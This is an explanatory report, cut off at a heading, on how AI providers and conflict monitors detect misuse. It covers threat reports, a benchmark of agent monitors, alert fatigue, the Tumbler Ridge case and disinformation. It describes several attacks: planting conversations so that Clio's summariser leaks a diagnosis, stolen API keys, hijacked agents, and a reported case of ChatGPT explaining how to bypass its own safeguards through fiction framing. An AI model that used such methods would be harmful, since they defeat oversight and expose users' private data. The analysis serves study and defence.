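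The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small and medium-sized publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which very few people seem to have read.

*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. These updates appeared in OpenAI's logs, but readers of the propaganda articles could not have known about them, and they shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The logs couldn't show whether anyone believed the propaganda, so OpenAI had to look at outside evidence such as followers, likes and official denials.

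The earliest Iranian article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so the campaign ran for about 15 months. The operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start, so OpenAI may have taken less than 15 months to detect them. Both groups hid their location with VPNs, which route traffic through another country, so OpenAI's ban on access from Russia didn't keep the Russian group out.

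Anthropic's September report covers a wider range of misuse, including dating-app fraud, surveillance, biological misuse and weapons development. In one case, criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters group stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This kind of misuse is harder to detect by monitoring accounts, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer with a normal history.

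The companies' misuse reports don't reliably show which kinds of misuse are common. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse." OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, includes four covert influence operations alongside scams, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two more groups of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI may cover foreign propaganda because it is a large share of misuse, or only because those cases interest readers.

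Threat reports are also poorly suited to covering most deployment harms, because they cover only deliberate misuse. When ChatGPT advised a parent against screening an infant for tuberculosis, for example, nobody intended to do wrong.

### Why ban counts don't measure recall

A ban count can at best show how many real cases a company caught, not how many there were. A company that correctly bans 1,000 fraudsters has caught 91% of the fraudsters if there were 1,100 and 1% if there were 100,000, but its published ban count is the same either way.

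Changes in the number of bans are hard to interpret too. Bans can rise because misuse has grown, because detection has improved, or because the company has tightened its rules and now bans more innocent people. They can also rise because one customer keeps returning with new accounts, which is the provider's version of event inflation. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first Alibaba pool would count as nearly 5,000 bans, even though they all belonged to one offender if Anthropic is right.

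Finding no misuse is equally ambiguous. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may have kept criminals away, or misuse of these models may have been harder to spot. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Anthropic saw employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu give up on Fable and switch to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. But some of the misuse therefore moved to a company whose logs Anthropic can't read.

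### A test of 17 monitors

Researchers can measure recall if they write the harmful conversations themselves. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent works through a task, and tested 17 monitor configurations on it. The user makes the harmful request in one part of the benchmark, and a third party tries to take over an honest user's agent in the other.

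Their main overall measure was AUC (area under the curve), which is the same as the AUROC used for hijacked agents. It is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gets 0.5.

They also measured timing. For each harmful transcript, they marked a window from when the agent first committed to anything harmful to when it carried out the overall goal. In one example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its *first* flag falls inside the window. The table shows four monitors, all built on Gemma 4 26B. It gives each monitor's best recall and timing while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

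| What the monitor does | Harmful user: AUC | Recall | First flag in the window | Third party: AUC | Recall | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything, judges the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 100% | 95% |
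| Picks out relevant quotes, then judges them | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 100% | 90% |

The second monitor has the best AUC for harmful users but is nearly useless against third parties. Even at its strictest setting, it flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts in the third-party test, so it has no recall score for that test. A company that tested monitors only on harmful users would have picked this one without discovering that weakness.

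All four monitors recognised most of the harmful users but rarely flagged them at the right moment. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The timing scores are a little too high because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test transcripts. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the scores for harmful users fell by about 12 points on average.

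Whether an early flag is a problem probably depends on how it is used. If it automatically stops the agent, it interrupts work that might have turned out to be innocent. If it only adds to an account's score, flagging early is fine, and arguably better. The flags on refusals are more worrying. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun. An investigator may want to know about these attempts, but anyone who counts each flag as a harm will greatly overcount harms.

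The permitted false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for mass traffic. At the invented chatbot company, where 1,000 of the 100 million daily conversations are harmful, it would produce about 10 million false flags a day, and only roughly one in every 10,000 flags would be a real case. Pramod and colleagues had a good reason to fix the rate, because precision in a benchmark depends on how many harmful cases its makers include. But a company can't infer from a recall of 96% at a 10% false-positive rate what its recall would be at 0.1%.

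The benchmark is too small to answer that question because its harmful-user part has only 583 fully harmless transcripts. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would mean half a million false flags a day.

The test has other limitations. A single AI model wrote all the agents' messages in the transcripts, and the test doesn't include the companies' own monitoring systems. Pramod and colleagues also warn that good results here don't show whether monitoring would catch an adversary who is trying to avoid detection.

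### Languages with little training data

The Russian and Iranian operators mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and Persian, so OpenAI's investigators can evidently work in languages other than English. But both languages have large amounts of text online, so these cases are little evidence that the investigators would catch misuse in a language with much less, such as Hausa. Threat reports can't show whether the company misses more misuse in some languages than in others, because they list only what it found.

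Indirect evidence suggests that the gap could be large. In the test of health advice in English and Hausa, the small open models did far worse in Hausa, while the large commercial model did only slightly worse. Classifying text is easier than giving advice, which is what the test measured, but a model that misinterprets a question about malaria is unlikely to detect a dangerous answer to it.

Cost makes this worse, because a program that reads every conversation has to be cheap to run, which gives companies a reason to use small models for the first layer. Clio's first step typically uses one, such as Claude Haiku. The larger models that handle Hausa better may therefore receive only a smaller model's summary of a conversation. Claude Haiku was not in the Hausa test and may do much better than the models that were.

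Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations in English and 45% in Hausa. If harm were equally common in both languages, the company's figures would show half as much in Hausa. The figures could also overstate harm in Hausa if the classifier treats unfamiliar wording as suspicious and flags harmless conversations more often.

Suppressing small clusters adds to the problem. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is in Hausa, a sample of a million contains 100 Hausa conversations. A harm that occurred only in Hausa would have to appear in half of them to reach the minimum of 50.

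None of this evidence shows how large the gap is in the companies' own classifiers. To measure it, a company would need harmful and harmless conversations in each language, written or checked by native speakers, and would have to publish recall and the false-positive rate separately for each language. A single score for all languages would mostly reflect English in most samples and could hide a complete failure in Hausa. Pramod and colleagues do not break down their main results by language.

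### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and most of them have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and point out that false flags can interrupt innocent people's work or send their conversations to a human reviewer.

Anthropic's reports show how much a company can learn from monitoring. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek by examining request metadata. While investigating traffic forwarded by Moonshot and DeepSeek, it found passwords, internal company documents and camera footage of one person under surveillance. The people who typed these requests thought they were using a different company's model, so they could hardly have agreed to Anthropic's monitoring.

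Business customers have objected too. Anthropic stopped requiring customer data to be stored on its servers after corporate clients complained, according to *Anthropic отказалась от обязательного хранения данных клиентов на своих серверах* ("Anthropic Drops Mandatory Storage of Customer Data on Its Servers") by Darth Sahara (2026), a pseudonymous writer for the Russian technology site iXBT.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes the replacement, which will keep the data needed to detect misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic argues that it can't give up monitoring altogether, because criminals steal customers' access keys and these thefts are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. The three-week attack with a stolen key supports that argument.

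The compromise leaves gaps. Anthropic announced it in September 2026 for a phased introduction starting later in the autumn, and promised eligible customers that it would retain none of their data from two of its Fable models until the system was ready. Until then, investigators have less history to search if something goes wrong. The arrangement protects a customer from outsiders, but it gives outsiders less protection from a customer that misuses the model, because that customer would control the evidence. It is also for businesses, and the products Anthropic lists for it don't include the ordinary consumer app, where people are most likely to discuss their health.

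For consumers, the companies' main reply is that tools like Clio let them study use without reading individual conversations. Annamalai and colleagues tested that claim on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. The attacker planted 49 similar conversations, so that the cluster would reach the minimum of 50 only if the patient's conversation joined it. The planted text also led the summarising model to repeat the diagnosis. The attack worked in up to 65% of cases, and the answers it produced were almost always right. The model meant to check the summaries for privacy missed major leaks.

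Anthropic questioned how feasible such an attack would be, but acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also commissioned an outside audit, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who knows about an outside research project and plants conversations for it to pick up. Their attack succeeded less often on larger datasets, and a real attacker might need to plant millions of conversations. But Anthropic says Alibaba's accounts sent nearly 3 million in a day.

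A minimum cluster size of 500 instead of 50 would require an attacker to plant ten times as many conversations, but a new harm would also have to reach ten times as many people before it could form its own cluster.

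## Alert volume, human review and alert fatigue

After a classifier flags a conversation, a person usually has to decide what to do. The hypothetical chatbot company's detector raises about 101,000 flags a day, of which 950 are correct. Reviewing a day's flags at three minutes each takes about 5,000 hours, or 630 eight-hour shifts. Because flags also arrive at weekends, the company would need nearly 900 full-time reviewers, before allowing for holidays. Three minutes is also very little time for a decision that could lead to police visiting someone's home.

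A company with fewer reviewers has to set its false-positive rate by how many flags they can read. Pramod and colleagues treat review capacity this way, looking for the monitor and threshold that catch the most harm within a fixed limit on false flags. One hundred reviewers can read 16,000 flags a day, which limits the invented company's false-positive rate to about 0.015%, less than a sixth of the detector's current 0.1%.

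### Reading fewer flags

The company could raise the threshold, read a random sample, rank the flags by severity, or let a second model review them first. The table compares these choices under invented assumptions. The higher threshold lowers recall from 95% to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%. The 10% of flags that look most severe contain half of the real cases. The second model has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first model's.

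| Choice | Flags that people read per day | Real cases among them | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 101,000 | 950 | 630 |
| Raise the threshold | 10,700 | 700 | 67 |
| Read a random tenth | 10,100 | 95 | 63 |
| Read the most severe-looking tenth | 10,100 | 475 | 63 |
| Let a second model review first | 1,000 | 900 | 6 |

Each choice misses different people. A higher threshold drops cases that scored just above the old one, such as those in guarded wording or in a language the classifier handles badly. A random sample misses 855 of the 950 cases, but it treats all kinds of harm alike, so it is good for estimating rates but unlikely to reach a particular child. Ranking by severity misses harms that look mild when they happen, so the tuberculosis advice and the question about replacing table salt would both sit near the bottom of the queue. If new flags arrive faster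 than reviewers clear the old ones, reviewers never reach the bottom, and the ranking acts as an unintended threshold.

For some harms, human review is too slow even when there are few flags. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the median window between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completed harm was ten messages when the user was malicious and two when a third party had hijacked the agent. An agent can send two messages in seconds, so only an automatic block could stop the harm. The reviewer would then decide whether to undo the block.

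### Ignored alerts in hospitals and security centres

The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every real case they read. Hospitals have some of the best data on whether people do, because prescribing software logs each drug warning and whether the doctor overrode it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found a similar range, 46% to 96%.

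Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) analysed 157,483 alerts from three years of outpatient prescribing. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 92% for patient allergy alerts to 12% for kidney function alerts, a difference that a single override rate would hide.

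Showing how severe each alert is seems to increase compliance. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction checker. Doctors complied with 29% of the alerts at the hospital that displayed them by severity and 10% at the one that didn't. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100% doesn't show that doctors paid more attention. Because the study covered only two hospitals, other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

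Computer security has the same base-rate problem as the chatbot company. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a system with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. Axelsson argued that operators would stop responding if most alarms were false, but based this on research into other kinds of work and didn't test it on security staff.

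Later field studies confirm that alert volumes are high. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained four years of network alerts from a working security operations centre, where analysts watch for intrusions. Over that period the centre received 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and recorded 11 successful attacks. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners attributed most alarms to legitimate activity that someone still had to check. Neither study measured alert fatigue in the sense of analysts missing more attacks as alerts pile up.

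### Overload or distrust

Reviewers could miss real alerts because they have too many to read properly, or because false alarms have made them distrust alerts. More staff would fix the overload, but would do little about the distrust if 99 of every 100 alerts were still false.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate mechanisms of this kind in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how many alerts they accepted. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same appointment, and by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over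 time, although they should have if clinicians simply grew numb to them.

These results fit overload better than numbness, if overload means having too much to consider at the moment of decision rather than working a long day. The results for repeated reminders are harder to interpret, because a doctor who rejected a reminder for good reason in March would reject it again in June even without fatigue.

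Distrust of alarms shows up most clearly in the laboratory. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted volunteers with alarms during a task. About 90% of the volunteers responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. For *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 collision warnings given to working air traffic controllers, 45% of which were false. Centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers can quickly check a warning against the aircraft on their screens, while the volunteers had much less information for judging an alarm.

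Reviewers may also miss real cases because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. About 1% of the invented company's flags are real cases. If its reviewers also missed 30%, they would overlook about 285 of the 950 cases, even with time to read everything. Reading a conversation is a different task, so this figure only illustrates the risk.

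The evidence supports both explanations in some settings, and suggests that false alarms do the most damage when they are hard to check. A reviewer at an AI company can read the conversation but often can't tell whether the user means it, which is closer to the situation in the laboratory experiments than in air traffic control. Alert fatigue at AI companies is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a test of it in these reviewers.

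### Warnings that people read and didn't act on

A warning can also fail when the people who receive it are paying full attention. On 11 January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informant who had orders to register the Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize hidden weapons. Headquarters replied quickly, forbade the raid and told him to inform Rwanda's president. The genocide began in April and killed about 800,000 people. The UN's inquiry, led by Ingvar Carlsson (1999), criticised officials for not bringing the cable to the Security Council.

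Too many alerts can't explain that decision. The mission had a narrow mandate, and the UN had recently lost peacekeepers in Somalia. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020) treat warnings as attempts to persuade recipients, who have to notice a warning, believe it and put it ahead of other business. They challenge the habit of blaming failures on leaders' unwillingness to listen, and give more weight to the political context, the kind of conflict, and the relationship between the person warning and the person being warned. Readers have no such relationship with a computer forecast. PRIO rarely learns what governments do with the VIEWS forecasts, so it would struggle to tell whether readers have tired of them.

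ESG companies filter what they collect before clients see it. Morningstar Sustainalytics advertises more than 70,000 sources for its *Controversies Research*, from which it reports over 1,500 incidents a month at more than 19,000 companies and other bodies. An investor with 1,000 average holdings would therefore receive about 80 a month. Each incident has one of five severity ratings, and clients can set their own thresholds to reduce the number further. A client who reads only the top two levels saves a lot of time but could miss a long run of minor accidents at one factory. There seems to be no published measurement of how many important incidents ESG analysts or their clients overlook, so fatigue is unmeasured here too.

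### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were students and one was an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged posts by the suspect in the later Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. She had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Management decided against it,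 The Decoder reported, and OpenAI banned the account.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the official explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, writing that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral to the police but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI also told a newspaper, in a statement that Edelson cites, that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The law may also have encouraged caution. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) explains that US technology companies generally can't disclose private conversations without a judge's permission, except in extreme circumstances such as an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

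The case was dropped at the last step, when someone had to compare a worrying conversation with a rule about imminent danger. This doesn't look like alert fatigue, because the classifier worked and a dozen people spent far more than three minutes on the case.

It is much harder to say whether the decision was reasonable at the time, because the conversations aren't public. A magazine article alleged that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting a request as fiction. But the article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The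 Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Outsiders also don't know how many other users wrote similar things that June and hurt nobody, so they can't tell how strong a warning the conversations were.

After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. The company may therefore have known less about her after banning her first account than if it had kept monitoring it.

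OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. Her letter of 26 February also said that work on the new criteria began "several months" earlier, so it probably started before the shooting. If the company had applied the new criteria to old flags straight away, it might have found the case in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon asked for such a review in March, covering every message flagged in the past year.

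O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. The same month, Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). British Columbia sued the company in California in September. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to warn police after flagging the conversations (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

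### Missed referrals and wrongful ones

Suppose that a referral prevents harm worth $B$ on average if the user is really dangerous, and causes harm worth $C$ if the user isn't. Referring a user with a probability $q$ of being dangerous then does more good than harm if

$$q > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If $B$ is 999 times $C$, the company should refer anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. At that cut-off, police would visit 999 harmless people for every dangerous one. That may be worth it to prevent a massacre. But $B$ depends on what the police can do, and a visit eight months before an attack may not stop it. $C$ also grows as the company lowers its threshold and refers more people, because officers who find nothing at hundreds of addresses may develop alert fatigue themselves and treat the next visit as routine.

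A case in Brazil shows how large $C$ could be. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had written to ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. Police thought he planned to act by 20 June 2026 and arrested him the day before. He spent 54 days in custody and must now wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son.

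InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026) ("Brazilian Arrested After Telling ChatGPT He Wanted to Kill His Son") carries the BBC's report on the case. The head of the state's cybercrime unit said that everything OpenAI had reported proved true when officers arrived. They found a rope with a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances. The farmer denies that he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. In September, prosecutors had still not charged him. The evidence may never show whether OpenAI saved a child's life or an innocent man was detained for 54 days, because the arrest prevented anyone from learning what he would have done.

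In a clearer case from Florida, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded details such as the places she frequented. OpenAI reported him, and a court gave him eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. Even so, the sentence shows that the court took the threats seriously, but it doesn't show that he would have carried them out.

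OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is roughly one for every 4 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the end of 2025. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of arrests or charges. The looser criteria alone could have increased referrals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of flags that reach each stage of review and the number of referrals that police later judged unfounded.

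For comparison, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is about 300 times as many per quarter. Software can match a known image against a list, but assessing a threat requires a person to judge what the user intends.

### Letting another model review

Companies have good reason to use a second model to review flags, because it can process 101,000 of them without fatigue. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists reasoning models among the company's detection tools, although trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations. In 2025, the company also set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel that alerts employees to worrying activity.

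The second model does so well in the table only because its errors are independent of the first model's. If both models instead misread the same tenth of the false flags, perhaps because both mistake crime fiction for planning, about 10,000 false flags remain. Precision falls from 90% to 8%, and people need 69 shifts instead of 6 to read the remaining flags, which is still far fewer than the 630 needed without the second model.

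Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Using another company's model as the reviewer therefore helps less than one might expect.

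Shared blind spots are worse than shared false alarms because nobody sees the missed cases. The second model receives only what the first one flagged, so it can't recover the 50 cases that the first one missed. It can also discard real cases that the first model almost missed for the same reason. If both models handle Hausa badly, for example, a threat in Hausa might barely reach the first threshold and then fail the second check. The human reviewers would see a shorter and more accurate queue, which would look like an improvement.

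Giving the second model more evidence should help more than using one from a different developer. In the ChatGPT health study, the same AI judge reached different verdicts when it was given what a user had disclosed earlier. The second model could likewise read the account's history and the full conversation. If it gets only the first model's summary, it will miss whatever the summary left out.

Reviewers may also defer to the model. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, pooled studies of decision-support software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. Reviewers could avoid this by reading some conversations before seeing the model's verdict.

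They should also read some of the flags that the model discards, although a small sample would prove little. In the example with shared false alarms, the second model discards about 90,000 flags a day, of which about 48 are real. Someone who read 1,000 of the discarded flags would have a nearly 60% chance of finding none of the real ones.

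## Manipulation of monitors and their sources

Most of the errors described so far are accidents. But governments, armed groups, companies and campaigners often care about what a monitor records, and some try to change it. They can do this in four ways.

| Kind of manipulation | Step it attacks | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing true reports | The harm reaching a source that the monitor reads | Comparison with records that don't depend on the press |
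| Planting false reports | Classification, because the monitor takes the article at its word | Confirmation by someone with separate knowledge of the event |
| Flooding the source with copies | Merging of duplicates | Tracing each copy to where the story first appeared |
| Shaping the wording | Classification | Running the classifier again on a neutral rewrite |

### Silencing reporters

Suppression is hard to measure because a dropped story leaves nothing to count. Researchers in Mexico have got around this by asking journalists and by tracking what newspapers publish after an attack. Lucas, Marshall and Riaz (2020) surveyed 1,153 local media outlets and found that drug traffickers had pressed a quarter of newspapers to change their reporting, and that local governments applied about as much pressure. *Silencing the press in criminal wars*, which draws on interviews with reporters at risk,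 suggests that some governors, mayors and police forces may have joined cartels in murdering journalists.

*How violence against journalists reshapes the profession* (Jurado and Morales, 2026) examines the killings of 45 Mexican journalists between 2010 and 2020, using news outlets' Twitter posts to measure their output. In the ten months after a killing, the victim's outlet posted about 240 fewer items a month, compared with an average of roughly 850. A monitor relying on that outlet could therefore record a fall in violence just after a murder.

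The outlets posted less about every subject, not only crime. A monitor can detect this kind of silence fairly easily by tracking how much each source publishes in total. An outlet that kept publishing at the same rate but stopped mentioning one cartel would be much harder to detect.

Threats can also change how journalists write. Dorff, Henry and Ley, in *How Violence Against Journalists Affects the News*, examined more than 8,000 crime stories that the national newspaper Reforma published between 2006 and 2016. As attacks on journalists increased, the stories named perpetrators and victims less often. Under UCDP's rule about known perpetrators, those omissions may keep a killing out of its data.

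### Two versions of the same war

Who appeared to be breaking the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine depended on which newspapers a researcher read. Zhukov and Baum (2016), in *How Selective Reporting Shapes Inferences about Conflict*, compared Ukrainian, rebel, Russian and outside sources. Zhukov's summary for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, gives a total of 72,010 violent events from 17 sources between February 2014 and May 2016.

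The researchers used each group of sources to simulate what would happen after a ceasefire. In the simulations based on Ukrainian sources, the rebels were more than twice as likely as the government to break the ceasefire unilaterally. With rebel sources, the government was almost ten times as likely as the rebels to do so. With Russian and outside sources, violations were rare and about equally likely on both sides.

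If each side reports mainly the shells that land on its own positions, two sets of true reports can lead to opposite conclusions. Confirming individual events would not reveal this selective reporting, because the events would all be real. A researcher has to compare the totals from different sources.

The outside sources were not a reliable standard either. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which had observers in the area, rarely named a culprit because it had to keep working with both sides. It used phrases such as "shelling was reported near village X". This caution avoids false accusations, but if one side was responsible for most of the violations, the OSCE's reports would hide that.

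Partisan claims also reach foreign audiences through respected outlets. Zhukov and Baum found 406 BBC stories that cited the Donetsk News Agency, the rebels' official outlet. They put this at 7.8% of the BBC's stories on the conflict, but their total of 11,040 stories would make it 3.7%. Citing the agency doesn't mean the BBC endorsed its claims, but a program that extracts events may not distinguish "rebels say" from a statement of fact.

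ACLED has rules for this problem in its Ukraine data. If each side reports on the same day that the other fired at the same place, ACLED records one armed clash and doesn't try to decide who started it. It considers the Russian defence ministry generally reliable on whether fighting took place, but not on how many Ukrainian soldiers died. If the ministry claims more than ten deaths in an event and no other source can verify them, ACLED records ten. The cap limits exaggeration, but an accurate claim of 80 deaths would also be recorded as ten if no other source could verify it.

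### A network of false news sites

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that look like news outlets. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) counts roughly 90 sites and more than 6 million articles, while Re: Russia counts 182 domains and subdomains that publish 20,273 articles every 48 hours. The sites mostly copy material from elsewhere. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* reports that they all use the same kinds of sources, such as Russian state media and Telegram accounts, and translate some of the material automatically.

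The network can make one claim look like many reports. In February 2026, more than twenty of its sites reported in several languages, without evidence, that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister by phone that the front was in a "catastrophic" state (DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026)). A program that counts each site as an independent source would find more than twenty confirmations of a call that may never have happened. Copies like these could also swing the majority vote in the OECD's AI monitor.

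About 40 of the sites, such as Kherson-News.ru, are named after Ukrainian cities and regions. A researcher who knows the region would probably recognise a fake local newspaper, but an automated monitor that prioritises local-sounding sources to improve its coverage could give it extra weight.

GDELT looks especially exposed because it accepts so many sources. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) found 96.4 million articles from 63,325 web domains in GDELT's data for the first half of 2023. It also reports that domains with ten or fewer articles supplied 46% of the dataset, but that can't be right, because ten articles from every domain would total only about 633,000. The figure presumably means that 46% of the domains supplied ten or fewer articles, which would still show how easily a little-known site can get in.

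In 2023, GDELT collected about 530,000 articles a day. At that rate, the Pravda network would supply about 2% of the total if GDELT collected everything the network publishes. That would barely affect a global count of events, but it could badly distort the count for one Ukrainian town. These figures don't show how many Pravda articles GDELT collects, or how many false event records result from them.

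Respected outlets also help the network by linking to its articles. ISD found 919 websites that had linked to Pravda articles in the year to July 2025, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. About 81% of these pages treated the article as credible, including pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, and only 3% explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. Some of the linked articles may have been accurate, since the network also republishes ordinary news. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages.

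The articles could also affect monitors by entering the training data of the language models that classify the news. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russia.

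That conclusion seems too strong. The model that DFRLab tested was too old to have seen most Pravda articles. It could reproduce a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. So a model does not necessarily learn the text in the archive. And a model that has learned a false story may still classify a new article correctly.

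Some people fabricate war news just to make money. In March 2026, DFRLab reported on a network of AI-generated YouTube channels whose invented headlines about the war in Ukraine had drawn nearly two billion views. The channels' creators probably had no interest in conflict databases, but a monitor that processed the headlines could record events that never happened.

### Greenwashing and pressure on raters

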